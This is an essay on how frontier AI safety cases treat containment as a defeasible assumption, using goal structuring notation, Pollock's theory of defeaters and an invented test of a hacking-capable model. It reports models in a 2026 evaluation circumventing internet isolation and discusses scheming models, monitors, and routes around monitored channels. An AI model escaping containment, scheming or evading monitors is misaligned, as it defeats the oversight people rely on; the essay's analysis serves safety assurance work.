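# Containment as a Defeasible Assumption in Frontier AI Safety Cases

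## Safety cases, containment and arguments that can be defeated

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. Since 2024, the companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, have started writing them too. Many AI safety cases rely partly on containment, the technical and organisational barriers meant to keep a model's actions inside a defined environment. For example, developers often disconnect the test environment from the internet when they test a model for dangerous skills, and their argument that the test is safe then depends on the environment staying isolated.

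A containment assumption is a statement, explicit or hidden, that the barriers will hold for the model and period the safety case covers. It can be reasonable and still turn out false. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation circumvented the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. How a safety case should treat such an assumption depends first on what safety cases are for and what sort of reasoning they contain.

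### From reactors and oil platforms to AI models

Safety cases originated in Britain. According to NEI Magazine, a 1957 fire in a plutonium-production pile at Windscale led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, in the same industry. British nuclear site licences still require safety cases. Guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains that a licensee must produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety and arrange for its periodic review and reassessment, so the licensee has to revisit the case even when nothing has gone wrong.

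The offshore oil industry followed in adopting safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea was destroyed on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) points out that the first was to require each operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) records that the resulting regulations dated from November 1992 and took effect on 31 May 1993.

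In energy, petrochemicals and transport, developers traditionally assured safety by following product design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the move away from this practice to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that the rules did not push developers to assess the safety of their own systems comprehensively. In a safety case, the developer has to argue that the risk is acceptably low, rather than only show compliance with rules, and the reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the argument is convincing.

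This appealed to people working on AI, where there was no settled rulebook and the technology changed quickly. Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases because developers can use whatever methods suit a particular system, and because outsiders can look for flaws in an explicit argument. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, had already set out a detailed framework in March 2024. That year the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made safety cases a research agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety frameworks, the company policies for managing severe risks.

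Some engineers think safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and just as hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. Feakins and colleagues argue that aerospace systems are safe to deploy because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, with testing as one step among many. AI developers, they say, tend to build the model first and then argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong in testing. This criticism applies with some force to containment, which is often a barrier put around a finished model. A through-life safety case would also have to cover who designed the barrier, who may alter it, and how alterations affect the argument.

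### The parts of a case, and an invented example

In an invented example, a developer wants to find out how good its new model, M, is at hacking. For three months, its staff run M in a closed environment, where it attacks practice computers they have set up. The top claim of the safety case is that the test will not affect any outside system. The case relies on the assumption (A1) that nothing in the environment can reach the outside network.

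A *claim* is a statement that could be true or false, and the top claim is the one the whole case is meant to support. *Evidence* is the material offered for a claim, such as scan results, configuration records and test reports. The *argument* is the reasoning that explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. People leave out the argument more often than one might expect. Feakins and colleagues point to a published AI safety case that puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no reasoning to connect them.

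Two further terms limit what the claim covers. The *configuration* is the model version together with its surrounding software, tools and permissions. If the staff give M a web browser in the fifth week, they create a new configuration that the old case does not cover. The *claim window* is the period for which the top claim is meant to hold, here three months. Clymer and colleagues use "deployment window" for much the same thing, and would require a reassessment before anyone extended it. Buhl and colleagues sketch a limit based on capability as well as time. Their example case includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and scaffolding (software wrapped round a model to extend what it can do), plus an allowance for further training. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer has to prepare a new case.

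A1 alone does not establish the top claim. If M writes a useful-looking program and an engineer copies it onto an office laptop, the program may affect an outside system even though nothing in the environment has reached the outside network. The case also needs the premise that whatever leaves by permitted routes is harmless. Clymer and colleagues include this in their account of isolation, which requires that the model can influence the world only through a few intended channels and that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome through them.

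The test also involves two arguments. The first is that running it harms nobody, and the second, made afterwards, uses M's scores to draw a conclusion about how dangerous M would be on release. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) gives a general form for the second kind: within a given test environment, under listed assumptions, a system shows some property over the scenarios actually run, and this supports a claim about deployment only as far as the assumptions justify it. The paper lists six groups of assumptions, including containment, how faithfully the environment represents the real setting, and how much of the system's behaviour the monitors can observe. It notes that a false assumption can invalidate a conclusion whether or not anyone wrote it down. Writing an assumption down makes it clear exactly what a counterexample would refute.

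### What containment consists of

The claim that "the environment is closed" covers several barriers, which different people build and maintain. A process sandbox restricts which files a running program can access and which operating system functions it can call. Engineers can also run the program inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system kernel, so that a program that escapes its sandbox is still inside the simulated computer. Network controls determine which traffic can leave the environment.

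Credentials (passwords and access keys) are a separate layer, because a valid key can give access to a remote system without any barrier breaking. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the simplest remedy, which is to keep credentials out of the sandbox so that they cannot leak from it, whether through a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker.

The last layer is the people who configure the containment. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the user selects the folder that the agent can work in, and a company's administrators can restrict which folders are eligible. The agent's access therefore depends on their choices. Similarly, people wrote the network rules for model M and some have permission to change them, so A1 is partly a claim about what those people did and will keep doing for three months.

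Another classification, in the protocol that accompanies UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, grades isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model has and whether it can execute code), host (whether it could escape to or compromise the computer underneath) and network. In UK AISI's design, the model runs outside the sandbox, and testing software, also outside, sends in the commands the model requests. The sandbox therefore confines the model's actions, but the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are elsewhere and need separate protection. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) instead describes the layers as a stack: the agent framework (the software that turns a model's output into actions) on top, then the sandbox, the host's kernel and the hardware. Engineers generally audit the lower layers rather than prove them correct. Moon and Varshney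 cite a flaw in the Linux kernel, named Copy Fail, that went undiscovered for nearly a decade.

Anthropic distinguishes containment from supervision and training by what each acts on. Containment limits what an agent is able to do. Under supervision, a person or a program looks at each action the agent takes and approves it or steps in. Training, along with instructions and classifiers applied to the model, shapes what the agent tends to do, but because models are probabilistic, the agent will sometimes act differently. Supervision can also miss things. When Anthropic's coding agent asked its users for permission at each step, they approved about 93 percent of the requests and paid less attention as the requests mounted up.

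The border between containment and monitoring is not always sharp. Clymer and colleagues count a filter that blocks dangerous actions before they run as monitoring, though it also resembles containment. Such a filter works only if it recognises the action as dangerous, whereas a missing network connection stops all traffic, harmful or not. Moon and Varshney separate methods that act on the AI, including training and the monitoring of its reasoning, from methods that act on its container. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident sorts the company's planned remedies under security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. A safety case should use one scheme consistently, so that a single filter is not counted as two safeguards, once as part of the barrier and again as a monitor. Containment and monitoring can also interfere with each other. Anthropic found that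 the virtual machine around its desktop agent kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their own computers.

### Reasoning that new information can overturn

Suppose engineers scan model M's environment for a route to the outside, find none, and conclude that none exists. The inference is sensible, but the conclusion could be false even if everything in the scan report is true. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines it as reasoning that is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so the premises support the conclusion only tentatively.

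The philosopher John Pollock did much to work out how defeasible reasoning operates. A person can rationally give up the conclusion of a defeasible argument while still accepting all its premises, which is impossible with a deductive argument. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* illustrates this with swans. A person who has seen many swans, all of them white, has reason to think that all swans are white. On seeing a black swan in Australia, the person must withdraw that conclusion, even though the swans seen earlier really were white.

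Information that forces someone to withdraw a conclusion is called a *defeater*. In the standard example, an object looks red to an observer. Pollock, in *Justification and Defeat*, calls this a prima facie reason to believe that the object is red, meaning a reason that creates a presumption. The observer then learns that a red lamp is shining on the object. The object may still be red, since red things also look red under red light, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so. The example goes back to Roderick Chisholm, whose idea Pollock developed into a general theory.

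Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think the conclusion is false, such as a report from somebody who has seen the object in daylight that it is white. An *undercutting defeater*, such as the red lamp, is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, and it leaves open whether the conclusion is true. Eliminative argumentation, a safety-case method that builds confidence by removing doubts one at a time, adds the *undermining defeater*, a reason to distrust the evidence itself. In the colour example, this would be the discovery that the observer had misremembered and the object never looked red. Pollock does not name this third kind, but he leaves room for it. In one of his examples, a reliable acquaintance warns that a bird expert is incompetent, and Pollock notes that the warning casts no doubt on whether the expert made the statement.

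All three kinds of defeater could arise for assumption A1, with the scan as evidence. If a firewall log shows a connection from the environment to an address on the public internet, the engineers have a rebutting defeater, because the log is a reason to think A1 is false. If they find that the scanning tool crashed halfway through and marked the untested half as clear, they have an undermining defeater, because the report is wrong about what was tested, though there may still be no route out. An undercutting defeater is harder to notice. If the scan ran properly but tested only for known kinds of weakness, and M turns out to be good at finding unknown ones, the report is still accurate but is no longer a good reason to believe A1. A reviewer who checks only whether the evidence is accurate will miss this kind of defeater.

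In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use "defeater" for any doubt or challenge to a safety case, and recommend that people outside the company help look for defeaters. This broad usage is convenient, but the three kinds of defeater call for different responses. The engineers can answer the crashed scan by running it again, but that would not address M's new skill. The logged connection calls for stopping the test.

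Two other features of Pollock's account carry over to safety cases. First, defeaters can themselves be defeated. If the logged connection turns out to be a clock error that attributed another machine's traffic to the environment, the original argument for A1 is reinstated. Second, when two arguments of equal standing defeat each other, Pollock holds that one should believe neither conclusion. His example is a windowless room in which one reliable person reports that it is raining and another that it is not. Withholding belief is neutral in everyday life but not in a safety case, where the system counts as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. If two competent engineers disagree about whether the environment has a route out, and the disagreement can't be settled, A1 has no support and the top claim is no longer justified.

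The third feature is what Pollock calls temporal projection, the presumption that what was true a moment ago is still true. Someone who compares two clock towers by looking at one and then the other assumes that the first clock has not jumped since they looked away. Pollock thinks we could not reason about the world without some such presumption, but it is defeasible, and we learn from experience how far to trust it for different things. Every claim window relies on it. The scan took place on one day and the claim runs for three months, so the engineers are presuming that the network, the permissions and M's abilities all stay much the same. That may be reasonable for a sealed machine in a locked room, but it is much less reasonable for a shared network that several teams can reconfigure. Copy Fail illustrates a different problem. The barrier had always been weaker than people supposed, so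 watching for changes would not have revealed the weakness.

### Inability, safeguards and trustworthiness

Clymer and colleagues sort arguments for AI safety into types, which they illustrate with a robber who might steal a diamond. One might be confident that the robber will not steal it because he is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control, or safeguards), or because he does not steal (trustworthiness). They add a fourth type for much more capable systems, deference to credible AI advisers, which is like taking the word of the head of a security service. Containment is a control argument, but arguments from inability and trustworthiness also tend to depend on it.

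An inability argument is supposed to hold in any realistic setting, with every restriction removed. A red team, a group assigned to think like attackers, lists the ways in which the model or its users could cause serious harm. It then devises safer proxy tasks that anyone following those strategies would have to be able to do, and shows that the model fails them even after extra training on human demonstrations. None of these steps depends on the model's environment. But the model must also remain incapable throughout the deployment window, even as users invent better scaffolding or somebody trains it further. Developers can keep testing the model after release and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous, but Clymer and colleagues observe that this requires secure weights. Developers can't withdraw a copy that is outside their control. An inability argument that relies on later correction therefore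 assumes that the weights are contained. It can avoid this assumption only if the model falls so far short of the dangerous skill that no plausible improvement would close the gap. Clymer and colleagues mention GPT-2, an early and weak language model, as unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

The developer is testing model M to find out whether it can hack, so the developer can hardly cite M's lack of skill as the reason the test is safe. It could extrapolate from weaker predecessors, but they provide little evidence about a model that is expected to be better than they were. Tests of dangerous skills often have this problem, so the safety argument has to rely mainly on the test environment.

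A developer who argues from safeguards accepts that the model could do harm if it were free, but claims that it cannot evade the measures in place. The containment assumption is obvious when the measure is isolation, but less so when it is monitoring. Suppose the developer argues that a second model reads every command M issues and halts anything suspicious. This works only if every command goes through the channel that the second model reads. A route around that channel would defeat the argument even if the monitor made no mistakes. To justify one of Anthropic's security standards, Clymer and colleagues offer a short argument that a model is probably safe if it cannot replicate by itself, or if its weights are secured and its "on-server actions are sufficiently well-monitored". Monitoring on-server actions is enough only if the actions that matter take place on the server, which is a containment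 assumption. Clymer and colleagues state the other half of the assumption explicitly, listing secured weights as a prerequisite for every control argument.

A trustworthiness argument can depend on containment even though its evidence is the model's behaviour. It concludes that the model will go on behaving well because it did so across a wide range of evaluations. Clymer and colleagues identify distribution shift as a main threat to this argument, since the setting in which people use the model may differ from the one in which it was evaluated. Evaluations in closed environments show how the model acts when it cannot reach any real outside system. If A1 failed during M's test, M would be in a situation that none of those evaluations covered, and its good record would be a weaker guide just when the developer most needed it. Theft raises a similar problem, because anyone with a copy of the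 weights can retrain the model, and a record of good behaviour does not carry over to the retrained version. Clymer and colleagues' framework therefore has developers justify claims about the deployment setting, such as the security of the weights, before they argue about how the model will behave.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness as models become more powerful. The safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) shows the shift from inability to control under way. It builds on an earlier Google DeepMind case that relied on inability alone. A table lists its defeaters with a status and severity for each, and some remain open. According to the commentary, many would defeat an argument from inability alone but matter less here because the case relies heavily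 on control mechanisms and other safeguards, and there is a strong case for dropping the inability branch altogether. That is a fair reply to those doubts, but it also means that the case depends more than before on any containment assumption among the safeguards.

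## Containment as a stated assumption

Engineers usually write an assumption down beside the claim that depends on it and make somebody responsible for keeping it true. For model M, the assumption is A1, that nothing in the test environment can reach the outside network. One reason to state assumptions this way is that no argument can prove everything. To prove A1, the engineers would need evidence about the firewall rules, the software that enforces them, and the kernel and processor underneath, as well as evidence that their scanning tool works. Wherever they stopped, they would still be assuming something. Stating the assumption at least lets other people see it and object to it.

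The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, gives reviewers similar advice in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Safety arguments are generally inductive, so in theory a further fact could always undercut a step. SCSC therefore asks reviewers to use judgement rather than seek an unattainable deductive argument.

The people who write a safety case also often cannot check the conditions it depends on. A company that makes brake controllers does not know which cars will use them. It can list the conditions under which a controller is safe, and the carmaker, who knows the car, can check them. Stating a condition also gives the operator a rule to follow. For model M, A1 becomes a rule that nobody connects the environment to another network during the three months, and that a named person approves any change to the firewall. If someone breaks the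 rule, the developer knows that the safety case no longer applies.

However, an operator can ensure only the conditions it controls. Staff can leave a cable unplugged, but they cannot remove firewall flaws that nobody has found. No operator could have ensured that the Linux kernel was sound during the years when the Copy Fail flaw was undiscovered. A1 is partly an instruction to staff and partly a prediction about how well the barriers will withstand M. Writing it down makes staff much more likely to follow the instruction, but does very little to make the prediction accurate.

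### Goal structuring notation

Researchers at the University of York developed goal structuring notation (GSN), a diagram language for safety arguments, in the early 1990s. High-risk industries adopted it, and Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in it. A volunteer working group at the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now maintains the standard, which reached its third version in May 2021.

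The argument itself consists of goals, strategies and solutions. A *goal*, drawn as a rectangle, is a claim, written as a single sentence that could be true or false. A *strategy*, drawn as a parallelogram, describes the reasoning that connects a goal to the goals beneath it. SCSC warns authors not to put claims in a strategy, because the goals below cannot properly support a claim there. A *solution*, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence, such as a test report. It is not a claim, so the author writes it as a noun phrase.

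Three other elements attach to the side of a goal or strategy. *Context* limits or explains its scope, for example by naming the system's design document. A *justification*, an oval marked J, explains why the author chose a claim or line of reasoning. An *assumption*, an oval marked A, is "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Authors can also put a hollow diamond under a goal or strategy to mark it as *undeveloped*, meaning they have not yet argued for it or have chosen not to.

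Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. "SupportedBy" arrows lead from a goal to the goals, strategies or solutions that support it, and from a strategy to goals. "InContextOf" arrows lead from a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. Neither kind can start at an assumption, so the rules don't let an author put evidence beneath one. An assumption also applies to the whole argument below the element it is attached to, while a justification applies only to that element.

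### Model M as a goal structure

Suppose that M's developer allows staff to take files out of the environment only through a review desk, where a colleague inspects each one. Its safety case might then look like this, with indentation in place of arrows:

- G1 (goal): The test of M will not affect any outside system.
  - C1 (context): M's configuration, as listed in the test plan.
  - C2 (context): The claim window of three months.
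  - S1 (strategy): Argument over the ways in which people could carry M's work out of the environment.
    - A1 (assumption): Nothing in the environment can reach the outside network.
    - J1 (justification): With the network closed, M's work can leave only if a person takes it.
    - G2 (goal): Files that staff export through the review desk are harmless.
      - Sn1 (solution): Report on the trial of the review desk.
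    - G3 (undeveloped goal): Staff take nothing out by any other route.

Neither G3 nor A1 has any supporting evidence. The diamond on G3 marks it as unfinished, but A1 has no such mark because the notation does not require support for assumptions. One of the checks that SCSC recommends is to look for claims that lack supporting argument or evidence. A reviewer making this check would notice G3 and pass over A1, although a false A1 could do far more damage.

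The engineers have some evidence for A1, the scan that found no route to the outside, but they would have to redraw A1 as a goal to use it in the diagram. If they instead attached the scan report to A1's strategy as context, they would be making what SCSC lists as a common error, since context should not contain material meant to show that a claim is true.

SCSC does not restrict assumptions to minor matters. One of its examples concerns a system claimed to fail less than once in a million years. The example's author attaches, as context, the statement that the system has no common-mode failures, meaning that no single cause can disable several parts at once. SCSC objects only that this statement would be more appropriate as an assumption, even though the failure rate could depend heavily on it, much as G1 depends on A1.

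Logically, an assumption is a claim like any other. When SCSC translates GSN into a machine-readable format, an assumption becomes a claim whose status is "assumed". Software could use that label to list every assumption in a large safety case. The list would help a reviewer find the assumptions but would not supply the missing evidence for them.

### Recording a challenge

Version 3 of the standard added a way to record objections. A dashed "Challenges" arrow leads from a goal or solution to any element or link it disputes, including another challenge. If the challenge succeeds, the author puts a cross over the target to mark it as defeated. Suppose the firewall log shows a connection from M's environment to the public internet. The engineers add the log as a solution, draw a "Challenges" arrow from it to A1 and cross A1 out. If they later trace the entry to a clock error, they challenge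 the log and remove the cross from A1. This matches Pollock's view that an argument recovers when its defeater is itself defeated.

SCSC tells authors to aim each challenge at the right part of the argument. It is easy to dispute valid evidence when the real problem is the inference drawn from it. This advice is hard to follow for A1. The firewall log rebuts A1, so the engineers can aim it there. But a crashed scan would undermine the scan report, and if M were good at finding unknown weaknesses, that would undercut the step from the report to A1. When A1 is an assumption, the diagram contains neither the report nor the step, so the engineers have no precise target for either objection.

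The standard also uses "undercutting" in two senses. Its advice on reviewing uses the word in roughly Pollock's sense. For example, a driver doing 80 miles per hour seems to be breaking the speed limit, but the inference fails if the road is private. Its advice on the challenge notation uses the word for any challenge that cites evidence directly, without a supporting argument. SCSC acknowledges the conflict in a footnote and promises to resolve it in the next version.

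Experts have to judge how far a defeat spreads up the diagram. A claim supported separately by the product's design, its development process and its field record may survive the loss of one of them. G1 has no such separate support, since S1 makes sense only if A1 is true. SCSC also leaves users to decide whether a challenge defeats its target as soon as someone records it or only after people have considered it. On the second reading, M could keep running while the engineers debated the log.

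### Conditions that travel with a component

Makers of safety-critical parts have long had to argue that a part is safe without knowing what system it will go into. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* cites three industrial standards that address this problem. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context" based on written assumptions of use. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, a compliant item comes with a safety manual. The equivalent in EN 50129, for railway signalling, is a set of safety application conditions. In each case the supplier's claim holds only under the listed conditions, and the integrator, the company that builds the part into a larger system, is responsible for meeting them.

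GSN has a method for joining arguments written by different companies. Each company publishes part of its argument as a module, and a contract records which claim in one module supports which claim in another. Whoever writes the contract has to check that the two modules have compatible contexts and assumptions. In an example from SCSC, a system needs some property to hold seven days a week, but the supplier has argued only that it holds from Monday to Friday, so the contract is invalid however good the weekday evidence is.

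A safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 shows what happens when an AI model reaches customers without such conditions. The case, by Phuong and colleagues, covered Gemini 2.5 and addressed scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from its overseers. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, the case's main claim is that scheming could not lead to severe harm in any internal deployment at Google or Google DeepMind.

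Google DeepMind argued, roughly, that a scheming model working under oversight could not cause severe harm without the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation. It tested for both abilities with proxy tasks and compared the model's results on the stealth tasks with people's. It concluded that the model lacked the necessary abilities and therefore could not do severe harm by scheming.

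Google DeepMind presented this as an inability argument, but the first step is true only if the oversight is good enough to catch any schemer less stealthy than a highly skilled human. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* therefore suggests that the case was really a control argument. Google DeepMind could assume that it had good enough oversight, but a customer who buys the model does not get that oversight. In a company where nobody checks the model's work closely, even a clumsy schemer might do harm, and the test results would not show this risk.

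The customer would have other difficulties too. Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm". Outside reviewers took it to mean more than $1 billion, but the fictional robotics company in the paper's example wanted to keep losses below $10 million. Some doubts that Google DeepMind's own authors had raised also remained unresolved.

Stating assumptions is still useful. Google DeepMind limited its claim to internal deployments, which is enough to warn an attentive customer that the result does not carry over. But the customer lacks a usable description of the oversight the result requires. A carmaker can measure the voltage range a brake supplier specifies, but "oversight good enough to catch a model with this much stealth" is much harder to measure, and an integrator who read it would not know what to build.

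The August 2026 paper proposes that AI developers supply this information. They would ship models with safety application conditions, which set out the assumptions behind the developer's claim and the duties they place on the integrator. They would also describe known ways the model fails or could be attacked, including ways it might scheme, and publish capability test results that integrators could use to decide how strong an adversary their own controls must withstand. The results would be valid only for an identified configuration, so that integrators would know when a change had made them out of date.

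If the developer of M sold it under this scheme, one condition might be that customers run it only on machines with no outside network connection. A research laboratory could probably comply, but a firm that wanted M to fix bugs in its online services could not, and would have to design and argue for its own controls. According to the paper, this work is far from trivial, and for one control its fictional company had to set targets from first principles because there was no earlier practice to draw on. Millions of businesses build on general-purpose models, and a condition that few of them could meet would protect the developer from blame more than it would protect the public from harm. The proposal is still an improvement on the present arrangement, in which customers receive no component safety case.

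### Unread assumptions and missing hazards

People may stop reading an assumption once it is written down. GSN makes this easier, since the author states A1 once near the top and it applies to everything below. In a large safety case, an engineer who works only on the part about the review desk may never see it. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision. They also cite Tim Kelly, whose doctoral work supplied GSN's standard method for building arguments and who by 2008 was complaining about safety cases that had become "shelf-ware".

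The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, published the Nimrod Review in 2009. He found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had been flying for some thirty years, and had treated the work largely as a paperwork exercise.

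Haddon-Cave thought GSN could encourage this attitude. If the top goal already states that the aircraft is acceptably safe, the people writing the safety case tend to look for support for that claim, and the case becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy that makes everyone overconfident. He also criticised consultants for producing GSN charts that were yards long and had become an end in themselves. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) treats the Nimrod as a warning against adopting safety cases without the change of mindset that should go with them.

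The people who wrote the Nimrod case already held the assumption that undermined it when they began. Asking them to list their assumptions might not have revealed it, because people rarely think to write down what everyone around them takes for granted. M's developer could easily hold a similar belief, for instance that the environment must be sound because it contained several earlier models without trouble.

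Feakins and colleagues propose to remedy this by analysing the hazards before writing the argument. In established safety engineering, the team first defines the system and its setting. It then identifies hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, and the events that could turn them into harm. The team eliminates the hazards it can and makes the others less likely or less severe. A named risk owner decides whether to accept what remains. The team then writes the safety argument to explain this work. Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases have largely skipped these steps and gone straight to dangerous capabilities and catastrophic outcomes, which leaves it unclear what counts as a hazard. They ask whether a badly specified goal in a model becomes a hazard only once it could cost billions of dollars.

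A hazard analysis of M's test would break A1 into the events that could make it false. An engineer might open a port to install software, somebody might leave a working access key on a practice computer, or M might find an unknown flaw in the firewall. The developer can largely eliminate the first two risks by installing everything in advance and removing all keys. It can only reduce the third, perhaps by adding a second barrier, and somebody then has to accept the remaining risk. When A1 appears as a single oval, a reader cannot tell which of these risks the developer has dealt with or who has accepted the rest.

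Feakins and colleagues also draw their own GSN argument to show how a safety case could cover a system's whole life and not only the finished model. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under this goal are two example hazards, dangerous weapons-related capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for every stage. Habli and colleagues add that frontier safety cases tend to cover a model's capabilities apart from any particular setting, although a working AI system usually combines models with ordinary software, hardware and human operators. Containment depends on all of these, so a safety case that covers only the model largely has to assume containment.

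### Faults of practice or of notation

Defenders of GSN can reply that careless authors would have written a bad safety case in any format. Both groups of critics draw their own proposals in GSN, which suggests that they object to how people use it. SCSC states that putting an argument into GSN does not make it true, and recommends that authors look for objections while they write. It also tells reviewers to check that the evidence exists and supports the claims, and to consider facts the authors may have left out. SCSC's slide deck *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) connects the new challenge notation directly with Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias.

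Version 3 also lets an author attach a confidence argument, a separate explanation of why a link or an item in the diagram deserves trust. The engineers could use one to bring in their scan. The slides list assumptions among the elements that can have one, but the text of the standard mentions only links and elements that refer to an artefact, such as solutions. Even so, an author could attach one to the link between S1 and A1.

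This reply is largely convincing for the Nimrod example, because no notation could have stopped people who were sure of their conclusion from looking only for support. It is less convincing for A1. Confidence arguments are optional, and the challenge notation can record an objection only after somebody has thought of it. The standard also defines an assumption as something that needs no support, and it does not limit how much of the argument may depend on one. An author who cannot support an awkward claim can therefore relabel it as an assumption by changing its rectangle to an oval, and the diagram will still be correct.

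Authors could prevent this by reserving assumptions for conditions that somebody outside the project has to maintain, and drawing anything the developer built or can test as a goal. A1 would then become a goal with the scan report beneath it. The engineers would have to add a new assumption beside that goal, that the scan covered every kind of weakness M could exploit. This assumption is much narrower than A1, and the developer is about to collect evidence on it, because the test is meant to measure how good M is at hacking.

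## Containment as a claim tested by searching for doubts

Once M's engineers have redrawn A1 as a goal with the scan report beneath it, they have to decide how much evidence is enough. A clean scan is consistent with A1, but so would be a second scan, a set of configuration records and a certificate from the firewall's supplier. People who already think the environment is closed could keep collecting such documents without discovering that they were wrong, as happened with the Nimrod safety case. Some safety engineers therefore recommend listing the reasons why A1 might be false, or why the evidence for it might be worthless, and accepting A1 only after dealing with them.

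### Eliminative argumentation

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, trace this idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that one could establish a scientific theory by refuting all the reasons it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, applied it to assurance cases, which include safety cases and similar arguments about security and other properties. They saw that engineers had no agreed way to explain how much confidence such a case deserves. They published a full method, called eliminative argumentation, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in 2015.

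*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt". On this definition, a scan report supports A1 only indirectly, by removing one reason to disbelieve it. The engineers become more confident as they eliminate such reasons.

A rebutting defeater is a doubt about a claim, an undermining defeater is a doubt about evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a doubt about an *inference rule*, which is a written statement of why the premises of a step would establish its conclusion. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the rule that a claim is true if the engineers have resolved every doubt about it. The undercutting defeater is that there may be a doubt nobody has identified.

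Evidence can itself be doubted, so an argument may have several levels. Diemert and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that it will snow in Vancouver tomorrow. One doubt is that the air may hold too little moisture. The forecaster replies that there is a storm nearby over the Pacific, but the wind could change or the storm might not reach the city. The forecaster offers evidence against both possibilities, but sees reasons to distrust that evidence too. The forecaster marks these last doubts "residual", which means accepting them without further argument. Another doubt about the snow is that the temperature may stay too high. Here the evidence raises no further doubts, so the forecaster marks it "OK" and the branch ends.

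A further mark, "unavailable", is for evidence that does not exist yet. In another example from the same paper, engineers have inspected and tested a software routine but have not formally proved that it is correct. A doubt is eliminated when the evidence against it is acceptable, residual when somebody has decided to accept the doubt, and open when the evidence is missing or the argument is unfinished.

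Marking a doubt "OK" still requires judgement. Diemert and colleagues concede that engineers often cannot eliminate a doubt completely, and they use "resolving" to mean reducing it until it no longer seems to threaten the case. The standard for an inference rule is stricter. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) explains that a rule is marked OK only if it is a tautology, with a premise deductively equivalent to its conclusion. No inference from a scan report to A1 could meet that standard.

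There is little evidence that the method improves safety cases. Bloomfield and colleagues mention reports of its successful use on real systems. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, adopted eliminative induction for a certification in 2018 after years of using GSN with a statistical method. The company thinks the change made its assurance case more honest, but it was judging its own work.

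### What Assurance 2.0 adds

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby describe a related method in their manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020). In an eliminative argument for A1, engineers would start with the statement that the environment is not closed and try to refute every reason for believing it. In Assurance 2.0, they first build a positive argument that the environment is closed, then search systematically for defeaters. The two methods overlap, because Assurance 2.0 also allows an author to attach the exact negation of a claim and refute it.

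Assurance 2.0 asks more of each step in the reasoning. Every step should have the form

(side-claim *and* sub-claims) → parent claim

so that if everything on the left is true, the parent claim must be true as well. The *side-claim* explains why the sub-claims are enough. Suppose the engineers divide A1 into two sub-claims, that the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic and that no machine has a wireless link. The side-claim would be that traffic could leave in no other way. Reviewers can attack it like any other claim, and in this example they would soon ask about the supplier's maintenance line. Bloomfield and colleagues want authors to fill any gap between the sub-claims and the parent claim, or to record it as a residual risk and justify accepting it.

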